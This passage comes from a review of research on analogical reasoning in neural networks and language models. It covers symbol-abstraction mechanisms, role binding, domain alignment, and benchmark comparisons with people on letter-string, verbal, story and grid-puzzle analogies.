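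Yang and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that neural networks can acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own form of symbol processing. This counters both the claim that designers must build symbolic machinery into networks and the description of language models as mere imitators of their training text. The experiments support the weaker statement that models from three of the four families tested solve some patterns in this way. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model really processes symbols or only approximates doing so. The traces of the fragments in the early heads' outputs might matter here. Both people and language models reason better about some contents than others, even when the logical structure is the same. If a variable carries traces of what fills it, the role "force" could differ slightly depending on whether an army or rays fill it.

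### Varied data and the origin of variables

Taylor Webb, who worked on the Llama study, later asked why such mechanisms arise. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), the models start from random weights and learn only ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt has one complete example and the first two items of another. Most of the models have the same design as GPT-2 Small, which had no significant symbol abstraction heads after its normal training in the earlier study.

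The new models did develop such heads, three of them in the first layer. These heads attended from the third item to its match, and their outputs were similar for the same pattern even when the items differed. So GPT-2's design allows such heads, and its normal training is the more likely reason it lacks them.

In the later two stages, instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads, the models used what Li and Webb describe as a rotation. In a simplified picture, the activation at the final position has one slot for the A item and one for the B item, $(a, b)$, and the output always comes from the second slot. For an ABB pattern, the model leaves the activation unchanged and outputs $b$. For an ABA pattern, it rotates the activation by 90 degrees to get $(-b, a)$ and outputs $a$.

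Probes support this account. The researchers trained a probe on ABA prompts and tested it on ABB prompts, and the reverse. In the first five layers, the probe perfectly tracked each item's role but always failed to track which item was the correct answer. From the eighth layer onward, it perfectly tracked the correct answer but always failed to track the roles, with the switch happening in between. Li and Webb suspect that the full set of heads would need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

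To compare training conditions, they measured how easily they could swap one role for the other. They averaged the activation at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts, which gave two role vectors, $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the activation $z$ at that position, in every layer, to

$$z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B.$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer the other pattern requires. A high flip rate means the role has a direction that works for items not included in the averages.

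| What varied in the training data | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 items | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules (100 items) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of items that only ever had one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

With 200 examples the models memorised their training data and failed on new prompts, so a low flip rate is no surprise. In the last row of the table, half the items had appeared only as A and half only as B. The models were still almost perfect on ordinary test prompts because they had learned which items go with which role. When the researchers reversed the roles, the models with a vocabulary of 100 failed. With much larger vocabularies they succeeded at every level of bias, presumably because it is harder to memorise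 each item's role when there are thousands of items.

Variables could also appear late. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer model became accurate while its flip rate was still zero, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer model with about half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb think it was too small to store the shortcut.

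In ordinary text, "tumour" nearly always names the thing that doctors attack, and "army" usually names the attacker. A network could predict the next word well by learning these associations separately for each field, without a common variable for "the thing under attack". But language models have large vocabularies and see a wide variety of sentences, and these conditions favoured variables in the experiment. The experiment used two patterns over arbitrary items, so either conclusion about medicine and war is a long extrapolation.

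### Attention is not necessary

Some features of the transformer seem well suited to representing variables, such as the separation of queries, keys and values. Li and Webb removed these features one at a time. A model that used the same vector for all three had a flip rate of 100%, as did a model that did not share feed-forward weights between positions. A third model, which replaced the dot product between query and key with a small network, averaged about 90%.

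They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a network of feed-forward layers that has no attention and receives the whole prompt as one long list of numbers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs and fell with role bias just as the transformer's did. The transformer was only modestly faster to train, needing about 20,000 steps to reach its best accuracy compared with about 40,000 for the perceptron.

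Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters and architecture does not, but their evidence is weaker for multilayer perceptrons than for transformers. A perceptron has no separate activation for each item, so Li and Webb added the role vector to its entire hidden state. The flip rate shows that the perceptron represents the pattern independently of the items, but not that it assigns roles to items as Llama's heads appear to do. Li and Webb leave open how it works.

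They found much the same thing in a second task, where the model reads pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall" and must give the attribute of a named person. The flip rate here is how often swapping the vector for "first pair" with the one for "second pair" switches the answer. It fell from 100% to 44% as more items became tied to one role, and was 23% with a vocabulary of five. The perceptron again reached 100%.

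### Learning a mapping between two domains

In all these tasks the model applies a pattern from the prompt to new items. Mapping one domain onto another also requires finding which item in one corresponds to which in the other, and this is what Minegishi and colleagues studied in the toy experiment with invented entities. Their default setup has ten entities in each domain. Every ordered pair of entities in the first domain gets a relation label, chosen at random from 10,000. The matching pair in the second domain gets the same label. The network trains on three kinds of fact:

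- **Direct facts** give an entity, a relation and the entity it leads to.
- **Two-step facts** give an entity, two relations in a row and the entity at the end of the chain.
- **Counterpart facts** give an entity from the first domain, a special symbol $f$ and the matching entity in the second.

The researchers held back 10% of the two-step facts and 10% of the counterpart facts for testing. By these definitions there are only ten counterpart facts, so each default run tests analogy on a single pair. They averaged results over three runs and also varied the number of entities, but the basic result rests on fewer test pairs than the accuracy curves suggest.

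Finding new counterparts was the last ability to emerge, after chaining relations, and it was much more sensitive to the training conditions.

| Setting | Networks found new counterparts | Networks failed, or succeeded less often |
|---|---|---|
| Number of relation labels | 10,000; also 1,000, though some lost the ability later | 100 |
| Weight decay | 0, and earlier with 0.01 or 0.1 | 1 |
| Width (numbers per activation) | 128 and 256 | 64, almost never; 512, less reliably |
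| Counterpart facts held back | 10% | 90% |

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, which discourages memorising. With a weight decay of 1, networks could still chain relations but did not find counterparts. Chaining improved steadily with size, while finding counterparts worked best at moderate widths. Deeper networks did worse at first, but Minegishi and colleagues recovered good results by adjusting the learning rate, so depth itself was probably not the obstacle.

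The number of labels matters because it determines how often relations within a domain share a label by chance. Each domain has 90 ordered pairs of entities. With 100 labels, about 36 pairs of relations in each domain would share a label by chance, so a label does little to identify the entities it connects. With 10,000 labels, the expected number of such pairs is less than one. Each label then almost uniquely identifies a pair of roles, and it identifies the same pair in both domains.

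### An example with three entities

The general and the tumour make the mechanism easier to see. One domain contains the army, the fortress and the countryside, and the other contains the rays, the tumour and the healthy tissue. The army attacks the fortress and crosses the countryside that surrounds it. The rays attack the tumour and cross the tissue that surrounds it. During training the network learns that the army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. At test time it must find the counterpart of the countryside.

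Suppose each entity's embedding has only two numbers. For simplicity, the first domain keeps its positions and only the second one moves during training.

| First domain | Position | Second domain | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | (0, 0) | Rays | (5, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Fortress | (2, 0) | Tumour | (0, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Countryside | (1, 2) | Tissue | (4, 0) | (2, 3) |

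Before training, the step from the army to the rays is (5, 4) and the step from the fortress to the tumour is (−2, 5). These steps differ, so they don't help find the countryside's counterpart. Adding their average, (1.5, 4.5), to the countryside gives (2.5, 6.5), and the nearest entity in the second domain is the tumour, which is wrong.

After training, both known steps are (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the countryside's position gives (2, 3), the position of the tissue. The network was never trained on this pair, but it can find the answer because the two triangles have the same shape.

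The shared relations explain how they could come to have the same shape. If the network represents a relation as a step too, "crosses" is the step (1, 2) from the army to the countryside. The network uses one vector for "crosses" in both domains, so the same step must lead from the rays to the tissue. With the rays at (1, 1), the tissue must be at (2, 3).

Minegishi and colleagues found a version of this in their networks. To measure how close counterparts are, they used Dirichlet energy,

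$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. If each pair counts once, the energy in the example falls from 41 + 29 + 13 = 83 to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

In the trained networks the energy dropped substantially before the model could find new counterparts. The attention head at the symbol $f$ increasingly copied information from the source entity, and the network added that to the representation of $f$ itself. The result was approximately

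$$e_t \approx e_s + f,$$

where $e_s$ is the source entity and $e_t$ its counterpart. The cosine between $f$ and the step from source to target rose together with accuracy. This is the same arithmetic as in word2vec, except that here the network applies one step to a whole domain.

Dirichlet energy is an imperfect measure of this. If the shared step in the example were (10, 10) instead of (1, 1), the energy would be 600, but the mapping would work just as well. The energy would also fall if all the embeddings shrank towards a single point, which would destroy the mapping. As Minegishi and colleagues note, the energy also changes when embeddings grow during training. The cosine with $f$ is more direct evidence, because the addition requires the steps to be parallel, not short.

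### The same signature in language models

Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar signs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, without training them further. The prompt described two groups of entities with the same relations and asked for the counterpart of one entity. In both models, the Dirichlet energy between counterparts, which is lower when their representations are more similar, fell in the later layers, at about the same point as the probability of the correct answer rose. In the 2B model, the two groups were only weakly aligned at layer 7 and clearly aligned at layer 21. The results were similar in Llama models and on E-KAR, a set of analogy questions in ordinary language.

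The alignment took many training steps in the toy network, but here it happened within a single run, as the activations passed from layer to layer. The model had never seen the groups before, so it must have worked out the alignment from the prompt. This suggests that a language model can align two domains without a stored link between them if the prompt describes both. But the evidence is a correlation across layers, and Minegishi and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not patch or steer the aligned activations. The counterparts could become similar because the model has already found the answer in some other way.

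### Structure held apart from identity

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did intervene on such representations. The idea of a cognitive map comes from research on animal navigation. A rat that knows a maze well enough can plan a route it has never taken, which suggests that it somehow represents the layout. Qin and colleagues tested 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relational problem, including family trees, comparisons of age and biological interactions. A prompt stated two relationships among three entities, for example "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a third that followed from them, such as who Alice's granddaughter is.

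Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers then asked how the models store "Alice has daughter Beth". One hypothesis was that the activation at "Beth" contains a tag meaning "has mother Alice". The other was that the model represents the relationship without any names and binds the names to it separately.

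To separate the two, the researchers combined activations from two prompts into what they call a mosaic. Suppose the second prompt reads "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the activation at the first "Beth" with the one at the first "Eve". If the activation at "Eve" contained a tag, the model should now output Daisy as Eve's mother. If it contained only a name and a role, Eve should take Beth's place in the first family.

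The model gave Alice as Eve's mother, which supports the second hypothesis. It also behaved as if Carol were Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second statement in the prompt still had the activation for "Beth". This rules out two simpler explanations:

- **The model stores only the order of the words.** The mosaic would then read "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", and nothing would connect Eve with Carol.
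- **The model stores two separate mother-and-daughter relationships.** The name "Beth" would be the only link between them, and the replacement would break it.

The results fit a third account, in which the model has a symbol for each of the three people in the family, independent of their names. The symbol for the middle person appears in both statements, so once the model binds Eve's name to it, she has both a mother and a daughter. The researchers found similar patterns in all 14 settings, in every model that could do the task.

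### Adding names to roles

Qin and colleagues propose that the binding is a sum. The activation for a name $n$ in role $s$ is approximately

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{sym}}(s),$$

where $\phi_{\text{name}}$ gives the vector for the name and $\phi_{\text{sym}}$ the vector for the role. If so, the difference between Beth as the grandmother and Beth as the middle person is the same as that difference for anyone else. They computed it from prompts in which one name had each role, then added it to one entity and subtracted it from another in a different prompt. The additive account predicts that the two should exchange places, and the models behaved accordingly. This is the parallelogram again, with names along one side and roles along the other.

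A sum looks like a poor way to record who does what. Adding role vectors to "sun" and "planet" does not help, because the total is still the same when the two swap roles:

$$(\text{sun} + \text{centre}) + (\text{planet} + \text{orbiter}) = (\text{planet} + \text{centre}) + (\text{sun} + \text{orbiter}).$$

The transformer avoids the problem because it never has to add the two brackets together. It keeps separate activations at the positions of "sun" and "planet", and attention can look up either. A sum within each position is then enough to tell a sun at the centre from a planet at the centre.

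The models mainly stored the family relationships as separate links and chained them when a question required it. They did not work out the whole family on a single map in advance. A small, scattered set of keys and values held the bindings. By changing these, the researchers could implant what they call false memories and change the model's answers in predictable ways.

This is stronger causal evidence for roles as variables than the pattern tasks offer, and the relations have real meaning. It also bears on analogy, because the activation for "Eve" could replace the one for "Beth" without any adjustment. The model must therefore represent the two families' roles in the same way. However, both prompts had the same wording and the same kind of relation. Swapping the activations for "army" and "rays", in prompts about a siege and a treatment, would test whether the role vectors also carry over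 between domains.

### What perfectly matched domains leave out

The invented domains of Minegishi and colleagues match in ways that real ones rarely do, most importantly in using the same symbol for each relation. In the three-entity example, one vector for "crosses" forced the two triangles into the same shape. In real texts, the wording would more likely differ, with rays that "penetrate" tissue in a radiotherapy textbook and an army that "marches through" the countryside in a military history. A network could use one vector for both only if it first represented "penetrate" and "march through" as the same relation. The experiment therefore skips the step where the level of abstraction could matter most.

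The symbol $f$ also signals to the network that there is a counterpart to find, much like the hint that Gick and Holyoak gave to some of their participants. Minegishi and colleagues found that networks could still learn the mapping without the symbol, though with more difficulty. Even then, there were only a few domains to choose from. A researcher with a tumour to treat has no list of candidate domains, and the fortress is one of a vast number of things that might be relevant.

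Real correspondences are also incomplete, like the one between the fortress and the tumour. Performance fell steadily as the researchers broke more of the correspondences. The networks still produced analogies when only some entities in the domains were related, and when there were several domains with several mappings.

The task also doesn't require judging which relations to carry over, such as keeping "more massive than" and dropping "hotter than" in Gentner's example of the atom. In the synthetic domains every relation carries over, the labels are random and no relation causes another. The entities have no attributes, so there are no misleading resemblances to ignore. Since all the entities start as arbitrary symbols, no two domains are closer to each other than any other two. The experiment can show that a network can align matching structures, but its domains have no equivalent of the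 distance between medicine and war.

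## How well models solve near and far analogies

Tests with real words, stories and puzzles can vary how far apart two situations are, which the experiments with invented domains could not. Researchers have argued since 2023 about what models' scores on such tests mean. Most comparisons with people used models released between 2022 and 2024. Newer models have surpassed these, so the scores are better evidence of which kinds of change cause trouble than of what current models can do.

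### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Letter-string puzzles can have more than one reasonable answer. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people change "i j k l" to "i j k m", but "i j k e" also fits under the more concrete rule of replacing the last letter with "e".

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (who had worked on the radiation problem) and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 outscored the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy without specific training. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found similar scores for GPT-3 on the original problems. They then changed the alphabet to test whether the models depended on having seen many similar strings in training. They moved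 2 to 20 letters out of place in some alphabets and replaced the letters with symbols in others. Each prompt included the alphabet to use.

For example, one fully shuffled alphabet from the same debate begins "x y l k w b f z t n" and ends "p d i c s e". If "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", then "p d i c" should change to "p d i s", because "n" follows "t" and "s" follows "c" in this order. As in the ordinary problem, the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet.

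Lewis and Mitchell also made some problems harder by adding differences between the example and the string to be changed, such as numbers in place of letters or a reversed order. The table shows the accuracy of models from 2022 and 2023 across ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Added differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
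| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

The last two rows leave out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's figure for one difference, which probably raises it. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models became less accurate when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. The hardest problems are less informative, because people and models did badly on them even with the normal alphabet.

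When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter or symbol came next in the alphabets, it was always right, and it named the previous one correctly at least 97% of the time. Misreading the alphabets therefore does not explain the models' failures.

In another test, people and models filled in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols lowered GPT-4's accuracy only slightly, from 81% to 79%. The researchers had left out puzzles that count up or down, so the symbols did not need an order. But when the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%.

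### Analogy or counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that problems with shuffled alphabets mainly test counting. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. They tested this by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run code.

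GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code. A version that could run code solved 22.5% when instructed not to use it. When it was allowed to use code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people (p = 0.92). Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code also helped, but left it well below human level. Without being told how to use code, the model converted the letters to numbers, which turns the problem above into "6 7 8 9 changes to 6 7 8 10, so what does 21 22 23 24 change to?"

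Lewis and Mitchell had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They wrote that a solver only needs to know what "next" means in the alphabet given in the problem, not that "p" is its 21st letter. They also pointed out that letter-string problems were designed to avoid arithmetic, and that code helped less with problems such as sorting a string.

The two sides' checks tested different abilities. Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter follows "t", and GPT-4 could answer. Webb and colleagues asked how far apart two letters were, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time. To solve the analogy, a model must first notice that "n" comes just after "t" and then apply that relation to "c". The dispute is partly about whether the first step is part of analogy or a separate skill. In Gentner's theory the relations are given before mapping starts, which favours Webb and colleagues. But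 a solver who cannot find the relation in unfamiliar material cannot use the analogy, even if they could apply the relation once they were told it.

Webb and colleagues compare the conversion to numbers with the way people restate a hard problem in a familiar form. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limit of the result. GPT-4 could transfer the relation between the strings once code had expressed both in a familiar format, but it could not do so reliably in the new alphabet.

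### Children, adults and models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, 2024) gave simpler letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. The journal version appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2024. Each participant attempted five problems in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with a list of symbols beginning `* @ % ! ^ #`. For instance, if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `! ^` should change to `! #`. The researchers ran each model about as many times as there were adults, using slightly different versions of the problems.

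| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did better than the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with the symbols. The children's accuracy did not change significantly between alphabets. The test conditions differed, mostly in the models' favour. The models received a worked example that people did not, and they read the Greek letters as names such as "alpha", which they could list from memory. Their prompts also included all the earlier problems, so they could learn from one alphabet to the next.

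When Stevenson and colleagues tested one rule at a time, the models easily doubled a letter or symbol, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order. With the symbols, they struggled to find the previous item or the one two places ahead. The researchers suggest that the models lack a general idea of an ordered list that they can apply to any new alphabet. This would fit the evidence that Llama 3.1 has no shared representation of "previous" and "next". It does not fully explain the results, because Claude 3.5 named neighbouring letters about equally well in all three alphabets and still did worse on the analogies.

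The models' mistakes also suggest that they sometimes described the change too concretely. If "a b" changes to "a c", then "g h" should change to "g i", but a model might answer "g c", copying the letter instead of applying the relation. Such literal answers made up 5% of Claude 3.5's responses, 8% of Llama's, 13% of GPT-4o's and 21% of Gemma's, while adults and children gave none.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, especially with the symbols, so the gap may have narrowed since 2024.

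A good score on familiar words can also come from association. In "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to what?", the correct answer is "chicken coop", but young children often say "egg", a word they associate with chickens. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged seven to twelve on 872 analogies of this kind. The models did as well as the children or better, and some approached the estimated level of adults. The results changed when the researchers controlled for answers that association alone could produce, and they concluded that the models relied heavily on association. But association did not fully explain why the models outscored the children.

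### Matching words to symbols

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed problems that connect word meanings with strings of characters, two domains with little in common on the surface. They tested 194 Brown University students, mostly undergraduates, and language models, the strongest of which were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B.

In the basic version, "square" goes with `C C C`, "rectangle" with `c c c` and "circle" with `C C`, so "oval" should go with `c c`. None of the three models did significantly worse than people. However, the characters alone are enough to find the answer, and GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 90% of the time when the words were removed. The researchers therefore wrote a version that required the words. In it, "torso" goes with `V`, "shirt" with `V # V` and "head" with `M`, among other pairs, so "hat"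 should go with `M # M`, because a hat covers the head as a shirt covers the torso. People and Claude 3 Opus gave the expected answer about 70% of the time, and GPT-4 and Llama only about 35%. Guessing from the characters would give 25%.

People were also better at recognising when the words did not help. Replacing them with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "fireplace", lowered people's scores by about 15 percentage points from the basic version, and those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 by 50 to 60 points. Shuffling the order of the examples lowered the scores of all three models but not those of people.

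The second set of problems depended on what the words mean. In one, "horse" goes with `* * * *`, "ant" with `! ! ! ! ! !` and "chicken" with `! !`. The number of characters is the number of legs, and the asterisk marks mammals, so "human" should go with `* *`. Solving it requires ignoring most of what one knows about horses and describing them in terms that also apply to people. The best model did at least as well as people in every condition, and better when two properties mattered at once. Musker and colleagues conclude that models can adjust how they describe a concept to suit an analogy, though probably by different means than people. Properties such as leg count are well documented in text, unlike the order of an invented alphabet.

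### Near and far word analogies

"Nose is to smell as tongue is to taste" is a near analogy, and "nose is to smell as antenna is to signal" is a far one. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, tested five of Meta's Llama models on 60 verbal analogies. All five did better on the near analogies than on the far ones, as people had in an earlier study.

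The researchers suspected that far analogies are harder because words from distant domains rarely occur together in training text. To test this, they trained small transformers on analogies between invented words. Each word had a hidden position on a five-by-five grid, and an analogy was correct if the step from the first word to the second matched the step from the third to the fourth. They split the words into two groups and varied how often a training analogy used words from both.

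When fewer than one in a thousand did, the networks solved new analogies within each group but did poorly on those that mixed the groups. They had learned the grid but could not apply a step from one group to the other. They succeeded if they first wrote out the relation between the first pair and then applied it. In the Llama models, step-by-step reasoning also tended to help with far analogies, but the effect varied and was reversed in Llama 2 70B. If the explanation holds for larger models, a model that knows both siege tactics and radiotherapy might connect them only after stating the relation in words.

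### Near and far stories

Stories allow a closer test of Gentner's distinction between relations and surface features. Lewis and Mitchell used 18 problems from a set by Gentner and colleagues. In one, a mule sees pears, thinks they are rotten and decides to get some to find out, but cannot reach them. In the analogous story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but cannot afford them. The wrong answer describes similar events with different causes. The same girl wants the records, cannot afford them and then tells herself they are probably boring.

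A June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right story in 18 of 18 cases when that story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. After the researchers rewrote the right answers so that their sentences no longer mirrored the original story, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. The order of the answers affected GPT-4's accuracy, but on average it did no worse than people. Eighteen stories are too few to tell whether paraphrasing lowered its accuracy more than theirs.

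Two larger benchmarks have since appeared. ARN has 1,096 problems based on proverbs. In each, a solver chooses the better of two matches for a story, so guessing gives 50%. Both the right and the wrong candidate can be near or far. In one problem, the original story is about hard work in an office that leads to a reward. The wrong candidate is also about work but ends in rejection, while the right one is about a couple who come through hard times. StoryAnalogy-MCQ has 360 shorter problems with four candidates each, so guessing gives 25%.

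### Rewriting stories at different levels

Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, tested whether describing a story more abstractly makes its match easier to find. In their system, a language model lists the events in each story and then rewrites them at several levels of abstraction. A program pairs the events of one story with those of each candidate match by how similar their wording is, and the system chooses the candidate with the best overall pairing.

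For the event "Johnny had too many projects", the rewritten versions include:

- a short label, "tasks workload", which the model can shorten to "workload" or make more general
- its role for the main character, "struggle"
- its place in the plot, "main event"
- a phrase for everything that happens at that stage, "work overload"

At the highest level, a single phrase describes the whole story. The table gives accuracy on ARN for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Near" and "far" indicate whether the correct answer is a near or a far analogy.

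| Method | Qwen, near | Qwen, far | Llama, near | Llama, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compares the events, answering directly | 52% | 52% | 76% | 42% |
| Model compares the events step by step | 79% | 42% | 75% | 41% |
| Program pairs the original events | 67% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
| Program pairs one-word labels | 67% | 46% | 64% | 46% |
| Program pairs one phrase per stage | 69% | 40% | 73% | 36% |

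Almost all the scores on far analogies are below the 50% that guessing would give. In many of these problems, the wrong candidate resembles the original story on the surface, so a method that relies on wording tends to choose it. Replacing the original events with one-word labels roughly doubled the program's accuracy on far analogies. On StoryAnalogy-MCQ, combining the labels with the events' roles raised that accuracy from 17% to 46% with Qwen and from 16% to 45% with Llama. When the models compared the events themselves step by step, Qwen scored 41% and Llama 28%.

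The best level of abstraction depended on the kind of analogy. When the right answer was near and the wrong one far, the more specific two-word labels did best, at 78% for Qwen and 75% for Llama. When the right answer was far and the wrong one near, the most general labels did best, but reached only 41% for Qwen and 42% for Llama. Phrases for each stage of the plot also suited near analogies, while a single phrase for the whole story suited far ones. With that single phrase, Qwen beat chance in all four combinations of near and far right and wrong answers, and so did Llama when it compared the phrases step by step.

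This resembles Gick and Holyoak's idea that each analogy has its own best level of abstraction. In practice, a solver who has not yet found the match does not know whether it is near or far, and so does not know which level to use. The results may also depend on the benchmark. ARN counts two stories as analogous when they illustrate the same proverb, and a single phrase about a whole story is close to its moral. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that some of these pairs have opposite plots, so matching their events would not help. Their system also rewrites text without changing the models' activations. The results therefore show that the level of description affects which analogies a program can find, but not that the models' internal concepts are at the wrong level.

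### Grid puzzles grouped by concept

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ConceptARC benchmark groups puzzles of this kind by concept, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count", with only ten puzzles per concept.

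For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates these puzzles. Each puzzle combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation to perform on them. For example, a layout with a hollow rectangle can be combined with "select what is inside" and "recolour it green". The researchers made 100 puzzles for each of 16 concepts and checked them all by hand. An independent annotator who saw only the puzzles named the intended concept for 96.75% of them. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

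The researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and have weights that anyone can download. The best were two models from 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 63% of the test grids, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, which solved 58%. Qwen solved 83% of the grids for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but only 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". Concepts that depend on position were therefore easier than those that involve comparing objects. The researchers left out commercial models to make their results reproducible, so the scores do not show what the strongest systems can do.

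Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Not all of this drop comes from failing to find the rule, since a model that knew the rule and drew each grid correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right in only about 60% of puzzles. But if Qwen had had the same 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. So it apparently found a reliable rule for some puzzles and an incomplete one for many others.

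More worked examples may help. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network of 18 million parameters on the worked examples alone. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids and 2% of the puzzles completely. With 24 per puzzle, it solved 77% of the grids and 58% of the puzzles completely.

They then examined whether the models represent puzzles with the same concept in similar ways. They recorded Qwen's activations after the third worked example and measured how often a puzzle was closer to one that shared a given property than to one that did not. Chance is 50%. In the early layers, puzzles with the same layout were the most similar. By layer 39, the operation mattered most:

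| Shared property | How often the puzzle that shared it was closer |
|---|---|
| Operation performed on the objects | 73.4% |
| Intended concept | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

The result for operations fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike. Qwen therefore grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the rest of the rule differed. Grouping by operation is a form of abstraction, but at a different level from the one the benchmark was designed to test. Two puzzles that share the idea of "inside" would tend to be far apart if one recolours the objects inside a shape and the other removes them.

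Qwen could still have a concept of "inside" despite the low figure for selection. The measure compares whole activations, so a direction for "inside" could exist but account for little of the overall similarity. Mondorf and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they did not change the activations to see whether Qwen's answers depended on these groupings.

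## Where analogies fail inside a model

A model can fail at either of two steps when completing an analogy. To complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", it has to work out from the first pair that the relation is "author of", and then apply that relation to *1984* to reach George Orwell. If no activation carries "author of" while the model processes the prompt, the model has failed to encode the relation. If an activation does carry it and the answer is still wrong, the model has failed to apply it.

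A network whose concepts are tied too closely to particular words should fail to encode the relation that two distant pairs share. A network may instead encode the relation but fail to apply it, in which case more abstract concepts would not help much. Test scores cannot distinguish these failures, so a low score alone does not show that a network's concepts are too concrete.

### An analogy between two novels

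Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, traced prompts like this one through three open models, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They built 50,000 analogies from AnalogyKB, a database that groups pairs of entities by relation. They left out relations that allow several answers ("interested in") or change over time ("head of state").

A model could fail on such an analogy because it has not learned who wrote *1984*. The researchers gave each model the prompts "The author of *Persuasion* is" and "The author of *1984* is", and dropped the analogy if the model could not complete both. A model could also succeed without using the first pair, because "Orwell" often follows "1984" in ordinary text. So they also tested "*1984* is to" on its own and the full prompt without Jane Austen's name, and dropped the analogy if the model still produced "Orwell".

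After this screening, 1,733 to 2,600 analogies remained per model, and the models solved 43% to 57% of them. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because the second check removed analogies that they found easy. The wrong answers are more informative, because in each case the model could give the right answer, such as Orwell, when a prompt stated the relation in words, but not when it had to infer the relation from an example.

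*Relation Before Entity* (2026), a study of factual recall, shows how well models apply a relation that the prompt states. Its experiment replaces the activation at the last position of one prompt, such as one about the capital of France, with the matching activation from another, such as one about the language of Japan. The model would then output "Japanese" if that activation held a finished answer and "French" if it held only the relation. At the best layer for each model, 79% to 86% of outputs were of the "French" kind and at most 11% were copied answers like "Japanese". The models therefore held "language of" separately from the country and could apply it to a new one.

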